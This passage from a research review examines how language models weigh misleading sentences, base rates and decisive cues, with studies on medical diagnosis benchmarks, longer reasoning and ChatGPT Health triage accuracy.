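Assertions misled every model more often than invented evidence did, even though they contain no medical information. Their effect depended heavily on their supposed source. For GPT-5.4, an assertion attributed to an authority raised the share of answers that matched it by 71 percentage points, compared with only 4 for one attributed to the patient.

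Models also mentioned the assertion less often than the fabricated evidence. On a subset of 1,153 questions, 73% to 93% of replies left out the assertion, depending on the model, and 10% to 54% left out the evidence. Of the replies that left out the assertion, 61% to 88% had adopted its answer, compared with 2% to 15% for the evidence. The two models with visible reasoning traces mentioned the added sentence in at least 81% of those traces.

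The resampling experiment used 40 traces from the DeepSeek model, 20 for each kind of sentence. In all of them the model had reached the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the sentence. The procedure had three steps:

1. Cut the trace off at a chosen point, with cuts four sentences apart.
2. Place the partial trace after the same question, without the misleading sentence.
3. Have the model finish from there 30 times, and count how often it gives the wrong answer.

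The misleading sentence is no longer in the prompt, so any increase in wrong answers must come from the partial trace. If 15 of the 30 continuations end in the wrong answer, the trace up to that point leads to it half the time. The median trace reached this 50% rate 35% of the way through with fabricated evidence and 72% of the way through with a bare assertion.

Linzmayer and Elhadad suggest that invented evidence shapes the reasoning early, while an assertion acts closer to the conclusion. The difference between the two is statistically clear, but the late figure is hard to interpret because any trace that ends in a given answer will tend to favour it more as the end approaches. The study had no comparison traces written without a misleading sentence. It also kept only questions on which the misleading sentence had raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points, so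 the traces may not be typical.

The procedure would also work for decisive cues. A researcher could move parts of a trace from the car wash question to the version where the person only wants a gift card. If the model then chose to drive, the partial trace must have carried over the need for the car.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

More reasoning gives a model more chances both to use the deciding fact and to be misled. It greatly reduced some models' errors on the questions about pairs of scientists. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning worsens performance.

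In the simplest task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant probability statements or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy on the version with probability statements fell to between 85% and 90%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. The reasoning traces suggest that models tended to try to use everything in the prompt.

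Another version resembles an altered form of the famous birthday problem. It says that in a room of $n$ people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Models often noted the similarity and then applied the birthday problem's complicated solution. Adding more irrelevant statements improved o3's accuracy, probably because they made the birthday problem harder to recognise.

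A third task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, and Claude Opus 4 relied on it when answering without reasoning. With longer reasoning, the model gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Including a few students with known grades in the prompt largely corrected this.

The results depended on how Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning. They either asked models for more or less reasoning, or had each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter and longer attempts. Comparing attempts produced the steepest declines in accuracy, including a fall from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 on the fruit question with five distractors. But an attempt may be long because the model has already gone wrong, so those declines overstate the harm from length itself. When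 the researchers asked for different lengths, the trends were mixed, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM-IC, stayed high with extended reasoning.

Later studies mostly find that the benefit of longer reasoning has limits. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises with length, peaks and then declines. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that longer reasoning starts to do harm at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), by Lee, Jo and colleagues, misleading passages written for each question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score across 11 datasets from 77.8 to 48.0. With distractors present, accuracy also fell as reasoning traces grew longer.

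Reasoning makes little difference when a model doesn't think to make the relevant check, even if the trace is long. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how far models rely on sources of varying quality. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B were influenced almost as much by sources with impossible statistics as by sources with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested whether models reach the right answer and then abandon it. They cut off reasoning traces after each step and forced an answer, mainly using small open models and questions about images. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average, but this requires knowing the answer in advance, and some of the gain comes from luck. A model that guessed independently among four options at five points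 would be right at least once 76% of the time. Luck can't explain the whole result, though, because models abandoned correct answers more often on open-ended questions (24%), where lucky guesses are less likely, than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Ordinary methods for stopping early cut unnecessary reasoning by up to half but did not reduce the number of correct answers that models later abandoned.

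## When common cases should win: base rates and the weight of evidence

A model that mentions an unusual detail but still gives the common answer may be right. Favouring the common hypothesis is an error only when the evidence against it is strong enough to outweigh its base rate. To detect this error, researchers need to know how much weight the model gives to the evidence and to the base rate.

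### Two weights

A more general form of Bayes' rule gives the prior odds and the likelihood ratio separate weights:

$$\log \frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = a \log \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} + b \log \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Setting $a = b = 1$ gives Bayes' rule. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, credits Grether with introducing this kind of formula in 1980 to describe human judgment. A value of $a$ below 1 means base-rate neglect, a well-known human error, and a value of $b$ below 1 means that evidence moves the answer too little.

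In the earlier example of a serious disease with prior odds of 1 to 199, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 600 should raise the probability of the disease from 0.5% to about 75%. If $b$ is 0.5, the sign counts only as much as one with a ratio of √600, or about 24.5, and the probability rises to only about 11%. The model's estimate moves in the right direction, but the benign diagnosis still comes out as more likely.

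A model with $a = 1.6$ and $b = 1$ also gives about 11%. It gives the sign its full weight but treats the disease as if only about one patient in 4,800 had it. Shavit likewise notes that when people revise their beliefs too little, this alone doesn't show whether they overweight the prior or underweight the evidence. A third possibility is a constant bias against naming serious diseases, which divides the odds by the same factor in every case.

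An experiment can distinguish between these explanations by changing the base rate and the evidence independently. The table shows the probability that each hypothetical model would assign to the serious disease.

| Invented model | 1 in 200, ratio 600 | 1 in 20, ratio 600 | 1 in 20, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 75% | 97% | 34% |
| Underweights evidence ($b = 0.5$) | 11% | 56% | 14% |
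| Overweights the base rate ($a = 1.6$) | 11% | 84% | 8% |
| Divides the odds by 24.5 | 11% | 56% | 2% |

Changing the base rate identifies the model that overweights it, but the other two faulty models give different answers from each other only when the sign is weaker.

If the model has no constant reluctance, the ratio $a/b$ determines which diagnosis it prefers. Doubling both weights therefore makes the model more confident without changing its preferred diagnosis. To outweigh the base rate, the sign needs a likelihood ratio above $199^{a/b}$. This threshold is 199 under Bayes' rule, where both weights are 1. It rises to about 4,800 when $a$ is 1.6 and $b$ is 1, and to about 39,600 when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5.

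The formula can't explain every override. When a detail rules out the default answer, as the parents' consent to the transfusion does, any positive $b$ is enough. A model that still assumes a refusal must have ignored the statement or treated it as less than conclusive, perhaps as a typo.

For graded evidence, the prompt rarely states the likelihood ratio. A model that uses a ratio of 24.5 will give the sick patient an 11% chance even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Measuring $b$ therefore requires finding out what ratio the model assigns to the evidence.

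### How far new evidence moves a model

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues took this approach with base models from five families in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). In one example, they measured the probabilities a model assigned to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the end of a sentence about the speaker's favourite author. They then put "I prefer reading social observers" before that sentence and measured again. The observed update is the change in the log-odds between the two names. The expected update is the model's own log likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities it assigns to the added remark after each name.

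The slope of observed against expected updates estimates $b$, with $a$ fixed at 1. Over 6,460 comparisons, the slope was below 1 for every model. Imran and colleagues list slopes for ten models, ranging from 0.30 for a small Falcon 3 model to 0.48 for Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters. At a slope of 0.48, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 600 has the effect that a ratio of about 22 should have. The updates went in the expected direction only 64% to 76% of the time.

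Imran and colleagues don't know why the slopes are so low. Slopes were lower when the evidence was less probable as text, and if this holds more widely, models would tend to update too little on rare cues. But noise in the expected updates would also flatten the slope. The experiment covered only models that had not been further trained as assistants, and the probability a model assigns to a phrase may not reflect a belief it would act on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied a similar measure to models playing games and found that their updating became less Bayesian over long interactions.

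*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error. Five frontier models chose experiments in batches, seeing the results of each batch before choosing the next. The seven datasets included protein engineering and catalyst design. Another model read 13,484 reasoning traces and estimated the probability the five models gave each option, such as a particular ingredient, of being part of the best design.

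These beliefs have no known correct values, so the researchers tested them for consistency. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change of mind. If it expected to become more confident in an option, it would already be more confident. An agent that over-reacts breaks this rule because its confidence tends to fall at the next step for options it rates highly and rise for those it rates poorly. Its beliefs also move further in total than the reduction in its uncertainty justifies.

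Both signs of over-reaction appeared in all five models. They remained when the prompt replaced chemical names with generic labels, and when it removed the chemistry altogether. Akke and colleagues corrected for measurement noise, which can make a perfectly rational agent appear to over-react. Beliefs moved most after the first results, which suggests that the data largely overwrote the models' prior knowledge. In the formula, that points to a low $a$ at least as much as a high $b$, and the tests can't distinguish between the two.

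Akke and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 experiment by He and colleagues, in which models reasoned repeatedly about forecasts and academic papers without receiving new data, and their beliefs drifted back towards the prior. The difference makes sense if models give too much weight to whatever is in their context, whether experimental results or their own earlier reasoning.

The value of $b$ can also vary within one model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), advice that contradicted a model's hidden first answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed an ideal observer's. For advice that agreed, the figure was 1.095. This sensitivity to contradiction does not necessarily mean that the model will heed a decisive cue, because contradictory advice tells the model that its answer is wrong, whereas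 the model usually has to work that out from a cue.

The strength of the evidence may also matter. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. They attribute this to uncertainty about how informative a signal is. Suppose someone treats every likelihood ratio as if it were halfway, on a log scale, between its true value and 10. A ratio of 1.5 then counts as about 3.9, and a ratio of 600 as about 77. The effective $b$ is 3.3 for the weak signal and 0.7 for the strong one.

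Akke and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models also over-reacted to weak signals. If the whole human pattern applies to models, they could give too much weight to noisy laboratory results and too little to a decisive cue. Neither the author experiment nor the biochemical one tested this directly.

### Base rates stated in the prompt

The weight $a$ is easier to measure because an experimenter can state the base rate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote problems with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. In one set, the test detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. After a positive result, the correct probabilities of a true case are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. Someone who ignored the base rate would answer 90% every time.

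Jhang tested six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On log-odds scales, the models' answers rose with the base rate at a slope near 1, with small errors. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, did well. Current models appear to have no trouble with this classic problem when both numbers are stated clearly.

Smaller models had more difficulty when the information was presented as a story. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini's answers were off by 10.9 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B's by 29.9. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one raised GPT-4o-mini's error to 19.3 points and lowered Qwen's to 18.3. An average error doesn't show whether a model misjudged the base rate or the evidence, so these errors aren't necessarily due to base-rate neglect.

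A prompt can also give a base rate alongside evidence that has no numbers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. The prompts gave the share of AI-written texts in the study as either 20% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds of AI authorship from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so it should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. Dividing the observed shift by 2.77 gives an estimate of $a$.

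| Models | Shift in log-odds | Estimated $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 0.06 to 0.51 |
| Five of their post-trained versions | 3.67 to 10.93 | 1.3 to 3.9 |
| OLMo 3 Think, post-trained | 1.21 | 0.44 |

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, therefore changed underweighting into overweighting in five of the six. The estimates depend on the prompt's wording. When the prompt named the human share first, the shift for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61.

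They also overstate how much the balance changed, because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds overall. Laubrock compared the shift with how much a model's log-odds varied between texts of the same kind. On that scale, the base rate moved base models by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3. This comparison is closer to the ratio $a/b$, which determines the preferred answer. The models also judged authorship poorly, and several rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A model that uses the evidence this poorly might do well to rely on the base rate.

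In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) used the models' own estimates as base rates. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, that a man and a woman work at a hospital and that one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Before any further evidence, the median probability that the man was the doctor was about 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude. They then told the models that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked for the probabilities again. They ran 420 sessions with each model.

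The models' answers were close to those that Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates. But in at least 99% of sessions, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the person who operated must be the doctor, whatever the prior. The experiment therefore provides almost no information about $a$. It does show a small failure to use conclusive evidence. Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions in which it estimated the likelihoods first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

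The models also gave very low ratings to a person who said that, when a man and a woman have both performed surgery, the man is more likely to be a doctor. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models use base rates themselves. However, if nurses never perform surgery, both people must be doctors and the speaker is wrong. The models' low accuracy ratings are consistent with their own estimates, but this doesn't explain why they also rated the speaker as unfair.

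Some broader tests of bias can't show whether models neglect base rates. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined base-rate problems with tests of anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number), sunk costs and attachment to the status quo. Prompts that should trigger these biases shifted the average judgments of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. The base-rate problems could account for much or little of that shift.

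Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Jhang's structured problems give numbers for both the base rate and the evidence, leaving only arithmetic, which current models do well. Laubrock's prompts give a number for the base rate but none for the evidence, so the model has to weigh one against the other. In the author experiment, both quantities come from the model's own probabilities. Most decisive cues in ordinary prompts are like those in the author experiment, so good performance on textbook problems is weak evidence that a model will weigh such cues correctly.

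### Three kinds of frequency

"Common" can mean having a high base rate in the prompt, being frequent in the world, or being frequent in the training text. These often differ. A disease may affect one person in 100,000 overall but one in five patients at a specialist clinic, and may appear in thousands of articles because it is scientifically interesting.

For a patient at that clinic, the right prior is one in five. If the prompt doesn't mention the clinic, the model must rely on general prevalence, which it knows only through text. The overshadowing experiments showed that the number of training examples can determine a default answer. If that number doesn't reflect prevalence, a model can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong prior. Lowering $a$ would reduce the harm in that case, but would make the model worse whenever its prior is right.

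### Accuracy on rare diseases

Rare diseases show how hard it is to tell these kinds of frequency apart. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models lists of findings from 2,000 published patient records and asked for the five most likely diseases. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 10 people per million. The table shows how often the models ranked the correct disease first, and how often a simple program that matches findings to curated disease profiles did.

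| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2% to 40.6% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Profile-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Reasoning helps less on ultra-rare diseases than it appears to, because DeepSeek returned no answer for some of the harder cases. On the cases it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points.

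A few well-known diseases inflate the accuracy gap between less-rare and ultra-rare diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 405 of the 1,167 less-rare cases in the full collection. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy fell to about 10% on less-rare diseases and was 1.3% to 4.9% on ultra-rare ones. The typical small model was then 2 to 6 times as accurate on less-rare diseases, compared with 9 to 25 times when each case counted equally. With diseases weighted equally, the program was instead more accurate on ultra-rare diseases (23.3%) than on less-rare ones (12.7%).

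Famous diseases also appear more often in training text, so Jiang and colleagues tried to hold text frequency constant. They couldn't count mentions in the training data, so they used the number of patient records for each disease in their collection instead. When they compared diseases with the same number of records, 95% of the per-disease gap remained. When they matched each less-rare disease to an ultra-rare one with a similar number of records, the gap grew slightly, to 107% of its original size.

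These figures seem to favour prevalence over text frequency, but the matched comparison has only 13 pairs, and the number of records may be a poor guide to what a model was trained on. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have separated prevalence from text frequency. They also mention a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that accuracy did not decline with prevalence and attributed differences in accuracy to how often medical articles mention a disease. That study used published case reports, so a disease's share of the cases depended on what doctors write up.

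Jiang and colleagues argue that the low scores reflect a failure to use evidence, because the matching program does much better with the same findings. But the program also has a profile of every disease, which a small model may never have learned. The program's score is also uncertain, because one curator account created 98.7% of the patient records and contributed to the profiles. Its 25.6% score already excludes findings that only the patient's own source publication links to the disease. A stricter control lowers the score to 5.2%, but the program scored 23.0% on three independently curated groups of patients.

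Part of the gap could also arise because models use prevalence correctly. If one disease affects 20 people per million and another affects 0.5, the findings must be more than 40 times as likely under the rarer disease before it becomes the better diagnosis. Nearly half the cases in the sample were ultra-rare, a far larger share than in any ordinary clinic, so a model that applied real-world prevalence would do badly on them even with $a = b = 1$. The matching program doesn't use prevalence, which helps it on such a sample but would hurt it in an ordinary clinic.

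Hospital notes are messier than published cases. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract rare diseases and findings from the notes of 145 patients, and medical students confirmed the diseases. The average patient had about 128 findings. Llama 3.3 70B did best of the five open models, ranking 20.3% of the diseases first and 40.1% in its top ten.

Even when the model missed the correct disease, patients usually had at least one finding from that disease's profile. Eiz AlDin and colleagues think this suggests that the models had the relevant information but ranked the diseases badly. But one matching finding is weak evidence, because some findings occur in more than 1,000 rare diseases and barely help distinguish them. Patients whose disease the models found had many more matching findings. The prompt asked only for rare diseases, and the results aren't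 broken down by prevalence, so the test can't show whether models overlook rare diseases in favor of common ones.

Researchers would have to establish that a model knows what a cue means before they could show that it ignored the cue. Hu and colleagues did this for pairs of scientists by asking about each deciding fact separately. For a rare disease, researchers could ask how often a finding occurs in that disease and in the common alternative, then add the finding to a case that otherwise fits the common one. If the model's answers imply a likelihood ratio high enough to reverse the diagnosis but it doesn't change its diagnosis, it is underweighting the evidence or overweighting the prior. If it doesn't know how the finding relates to either disease, it lacks the necessary knowledge, and telling it to pay more attention to unusual details won't help.

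## Missed warning signs in diagnosis and triage

In medicine, the detail that rules out the usual answer may be a warning sign, so a model that gives the usual answer anyway can cause harm. Kim and colleagues wrote the 100 multiple-choice questions in their test, mARC-QA, around details that make a familiar medical association lead to the wrong answer. At least two of three physicians had to agree that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer each question, so few errors should come from missing knowledge.

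In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner but has no brain, and so can't have a brain bleed. The patient's EEG is abnormal, but it would be in anyone without a brain. The only remaining sign is lethargy, and the question doesn't specify whether it is new, so the right answer is to ask for more history before treating anything.

In another question, someone has taken a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended checking the pressure again, which is the usual response to a doubtful reading, and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for measuring it on the forehead.

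Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. The newest models tested are about two years old, so these scores don't show how current models perform.

The physicians and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, had trouble with different questions. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, the physicians averaged 36% and the model averaged 51%. On the other 80, the physicians averaged 73% and the model must have scored about 52%. Kim and colleagues examined nine of the questions on which the model beat the physicians and found that it had followed the constraints in the text while most of the physicians had not, so the default answers evidently misled people too.

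### One finding swapped for another

mARC-QA has no ordinary versions of its questions, so a wrong answer could come from a default or just from poor reasoning. MedEinst, the set of paired cases by Chen and colleagues, has 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. The researchers built them in four steps:

1. They took simulated patients from a public dataset and kept those for whom the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor differed in probability by less than half a percentage point.
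2. A language model turned each patient's list of findings into a first-person account.
3. A model picked out the finding that best separated the two diagnoses and replaced it with one typical of the competing disease.
4. Three models judged whether the altered case pointed to the competing disease, and at least two had to agree.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, a fast heartbeat, low blood oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the ordinary version, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the altered version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so the correct diagnosis is a clot in the lung. The family history appears in both versions, but in the altered one it is misleading.

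Four experienced physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs against seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether both cases were plausible and both diagnoses appropriate. They passed 96.1% of these pairs. If the unchecked pairs are equally good, about 150 of them are flawed, which is far too few to explain the models' errors.

These criteria may not settle a doubt about the chest-pain case. A past clot makes a clot in the lung more likely, but a young smoker with this family history could still have a collapsed lung. Chen and colleagues overstate the evidence when they describe the past clot as ruling that out. The altered finding in pairs like this one changes which diagnosis is more probable, unlike the absence of a brain, which makes the default answer impossible.

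GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the ordinary cases correctly, the highest rate of any model tested without additional machinery. It got both versions right in only 15.8% of pairs, and its trap rate was 51.9%. In numbers of pairs, this works out as follows:

| GPT-5's answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version correct | about 2,923 |
| – altered version also correct | about 849 |
| – original diagnosis repeated | about 1,516 |
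| – some third disease named | about 558 |

The model changed its answer to the right disease, possibly by chance in some cases, in about 29% of the pairs whose ordinary version it had solved, and to the wrong disease in another 19%.

GPT-5 had also been one of the three judges in step 4. As a judge, it was given the new diagnosis and only had to decide whether the case supported it, which is easier than finding the diagnosis among 49. It may well have been able to recognise many of the diagnoses it failed to give.

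#### Resemblance more than prevalence

Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to strong statistical priors, and note high trap rates for diseases that resemble common conditions such as flu and anxiety. But the half-point rule in step 1 selected patients for whom the two diagnoses were almost equally probable, so base rates shouldn't favor the original diagnosis much. It is more likely that the models err because everything in the account except the swapped finding still describes a typical patient with the original disease. MedEinst is therefore better evidence that models rely too much on resemblance than that they neglect rare diseases, on which they also do badly for partly different reasons.

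The same rule made the ordinary cases close calls. That may be why even GPT-5 missed nearly half of them.

#### How GPT-5 went wrong

Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors into three groups, which match the three failures that a reasoning trace can reveal. The key finding was missing from the reasoning in about 35% of errors, mentioned but analysed too little in 43% (a cue without effect), and explained away in 22%.

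The last two percentages are probably shares of all the errors, because the three figures add up to 100. The text describes them as shares of the cases in which the model acknowledged the key finding, but that would make them 28% and 14% of all errors and leave 23% unexplained. On the more plausible reading, GPT-5 mentioned the finding in nearly two-thirds of its errors, so a prompt that only pointed out the finding would leave many of them uncorrected.

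GPT-5 itself did the sorting, and human experts checked only a subset.

#### Are stronger models more susceptible?

Chen and colleagues argue that better models develop stronger priors and so fall into the trap more often. Their main examples are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest accuracy on ordinary cases and trap rates of 52% and 61%. They also report no meaningful correlation between trap rate and model size.

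The full table gives mixed support to the claim about accuracy. Across the 15 language models, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary cases and trap rate is about 0.49. It falls to 0.26 without the two weakest models, both small medical ones. Among the ten general-purpose models the correlation is 0.76, but GPT-5 and Gemini account for much of that. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with only middling accuracy, has the highest trap rate, at 66%.

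A bigger problem is that the trap rate counts only one kind of error. The next table shows how each model did on the pairs whose ordinary version it solved.

| Model | Ordinary cases correct | Repeats the original diagnosis | Gives the correct new one | Names a third disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0% | 66.1% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
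| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 41.8% |

Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate of the 15 models, but only because it names so many unrelated diseases. It gives the correct new diagnosis less often than GPT-5, which does about as well as Claude and Qwen on the altered cases and solved both versions of more pairs than any other model. Gemini's results support the claim that a strong model can be especially prone to repeating itself, but GPT-5's mostly don't. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the table can't show whether the pattern holds for later ones.

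### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on how urgently to seek care.

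They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with test results and examination findings and one without. They then ran each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which gave 960 replies. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had commented on the symptoms (for instance by playing them down), and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. Three physicians set the correct level of care from clinical guidelines. In half of the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels. The results for the other half were:

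| Correct advice | Scenarios | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triages 52% of emergencies comes from the last row, which covers only two conditions. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. The tool under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool triaged them correctly in all 128 replies. Across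 all six emergencies, the under-triage rate is 17%. Both percentages depend mostly on which emergencies the researchers chose.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the carbon dioxide in the patient's blood was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that their breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health identified the raised level as an early sign of poor ventilation, but discounted it on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

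The test results may have made the tool's answers worse in the ketoacidosis case. All five errors occurred when the results were included, and without them the tool sent the patient to the emergency department every time. One of the mistaken replies called the patient's potassium and creatinine levels reassuring. Those levels don't rule out the emergency, so they seem to have acted as distractors.

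Test results had the opposite effect on harmless complaints. The tool recommended too much care in 95% of replies without them and 34% with them. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases are rare in the training text, which would pull advice towards moderate urgency. "See a doctor soon" would then be the default answer for both the sore throat and the asthma attack. The perfect results on textbook emergencies also fit this explanation, since a stroke has its own strong default answer.

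#### When relatives play symptoms down

The study's other widely quoted figure is an odds ratio of 11.7 for comments by family or friends. It applies only to the borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels of care. In those cases, the tool departed from its usual recommendation about four times as often when such a comment was included (13.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% without one). The odds ratio is larger because it comes from a statistical model that compares replies to the same case.

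epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, a summary for clinicians, describes this as a shift towards less urgent care. But Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that only 21 of the 40 shifts went in that direction. Only about 3 of the 480 replies to borderline cases fell below the range that the physicians accepted. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment than without, a difference that could be chance. The comments are distractors with a measurable effect, like the misleading sentences in other medical tests, but there is little evidence that they caused missed emergencies here.

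#### Crisis banners and stated confidence

ChatGPT Health also displays a banner with a crisis helpline when it detects a risk of suicide. The banner was unreliable across seven scenarios, but laboratory results were not the consistent cause. In one scenario, where the person had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 replies without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them, as if the irrelevant data had obscured the warning sign. In two others, it appeared more often with the results than without, and in the remaining four it never appeared.

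Users can't rely on the tool's confidence to identify its errors. Its stated confidence averaged 79% for correct replies and 76% for wrong ones, and within a case it had no clear relation to accuracy. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar problem in other systems, which reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including their ratings of all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

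### How the answer format changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. According to the medical magazine Pulse, OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the tool. One of the journal's reviewers had suggested letting it answer freely.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested this in two replications. They used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they couldn't access ChatGPT Health in their region.

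The first replication used 17 newly written scenarios. Five models gave the right advice 63.6% of the time under the original study's rules and 70.1% of the time when they replied freely to an ordinary patient's message. The difference was much larger for one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and 25 times in free text. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 0 and 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

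The second replication tested six models on the original study's 60 cases, without the 16 variants. It varied the wording and the answer format separately. The last column covers the two asthma and two ketoacidosis cases that the 52% figure is based on.

| Wording of the case | Answer | Acceptable advice, all cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
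| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text did worse this time, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn the general claim in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation improves triage.

Much of the under-triage in free text may come from the scoring. Two language models converted each reply into one of the four letters, and whenever they scored a reply below "emergency department", they chose "within 24–48 hours". Many of those replies told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose test was high or they couldn't do one. The four-letter scale has no option for such a plan. A physician read a sample of 23 replies and rated 20 as safe.

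Free-text replies of this kind are common. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later test of triage advice to patients, ChatGPT-5.5 answers a vague question about dizziness with self-care advice, conditions for seeking urgent care and a request for more information.

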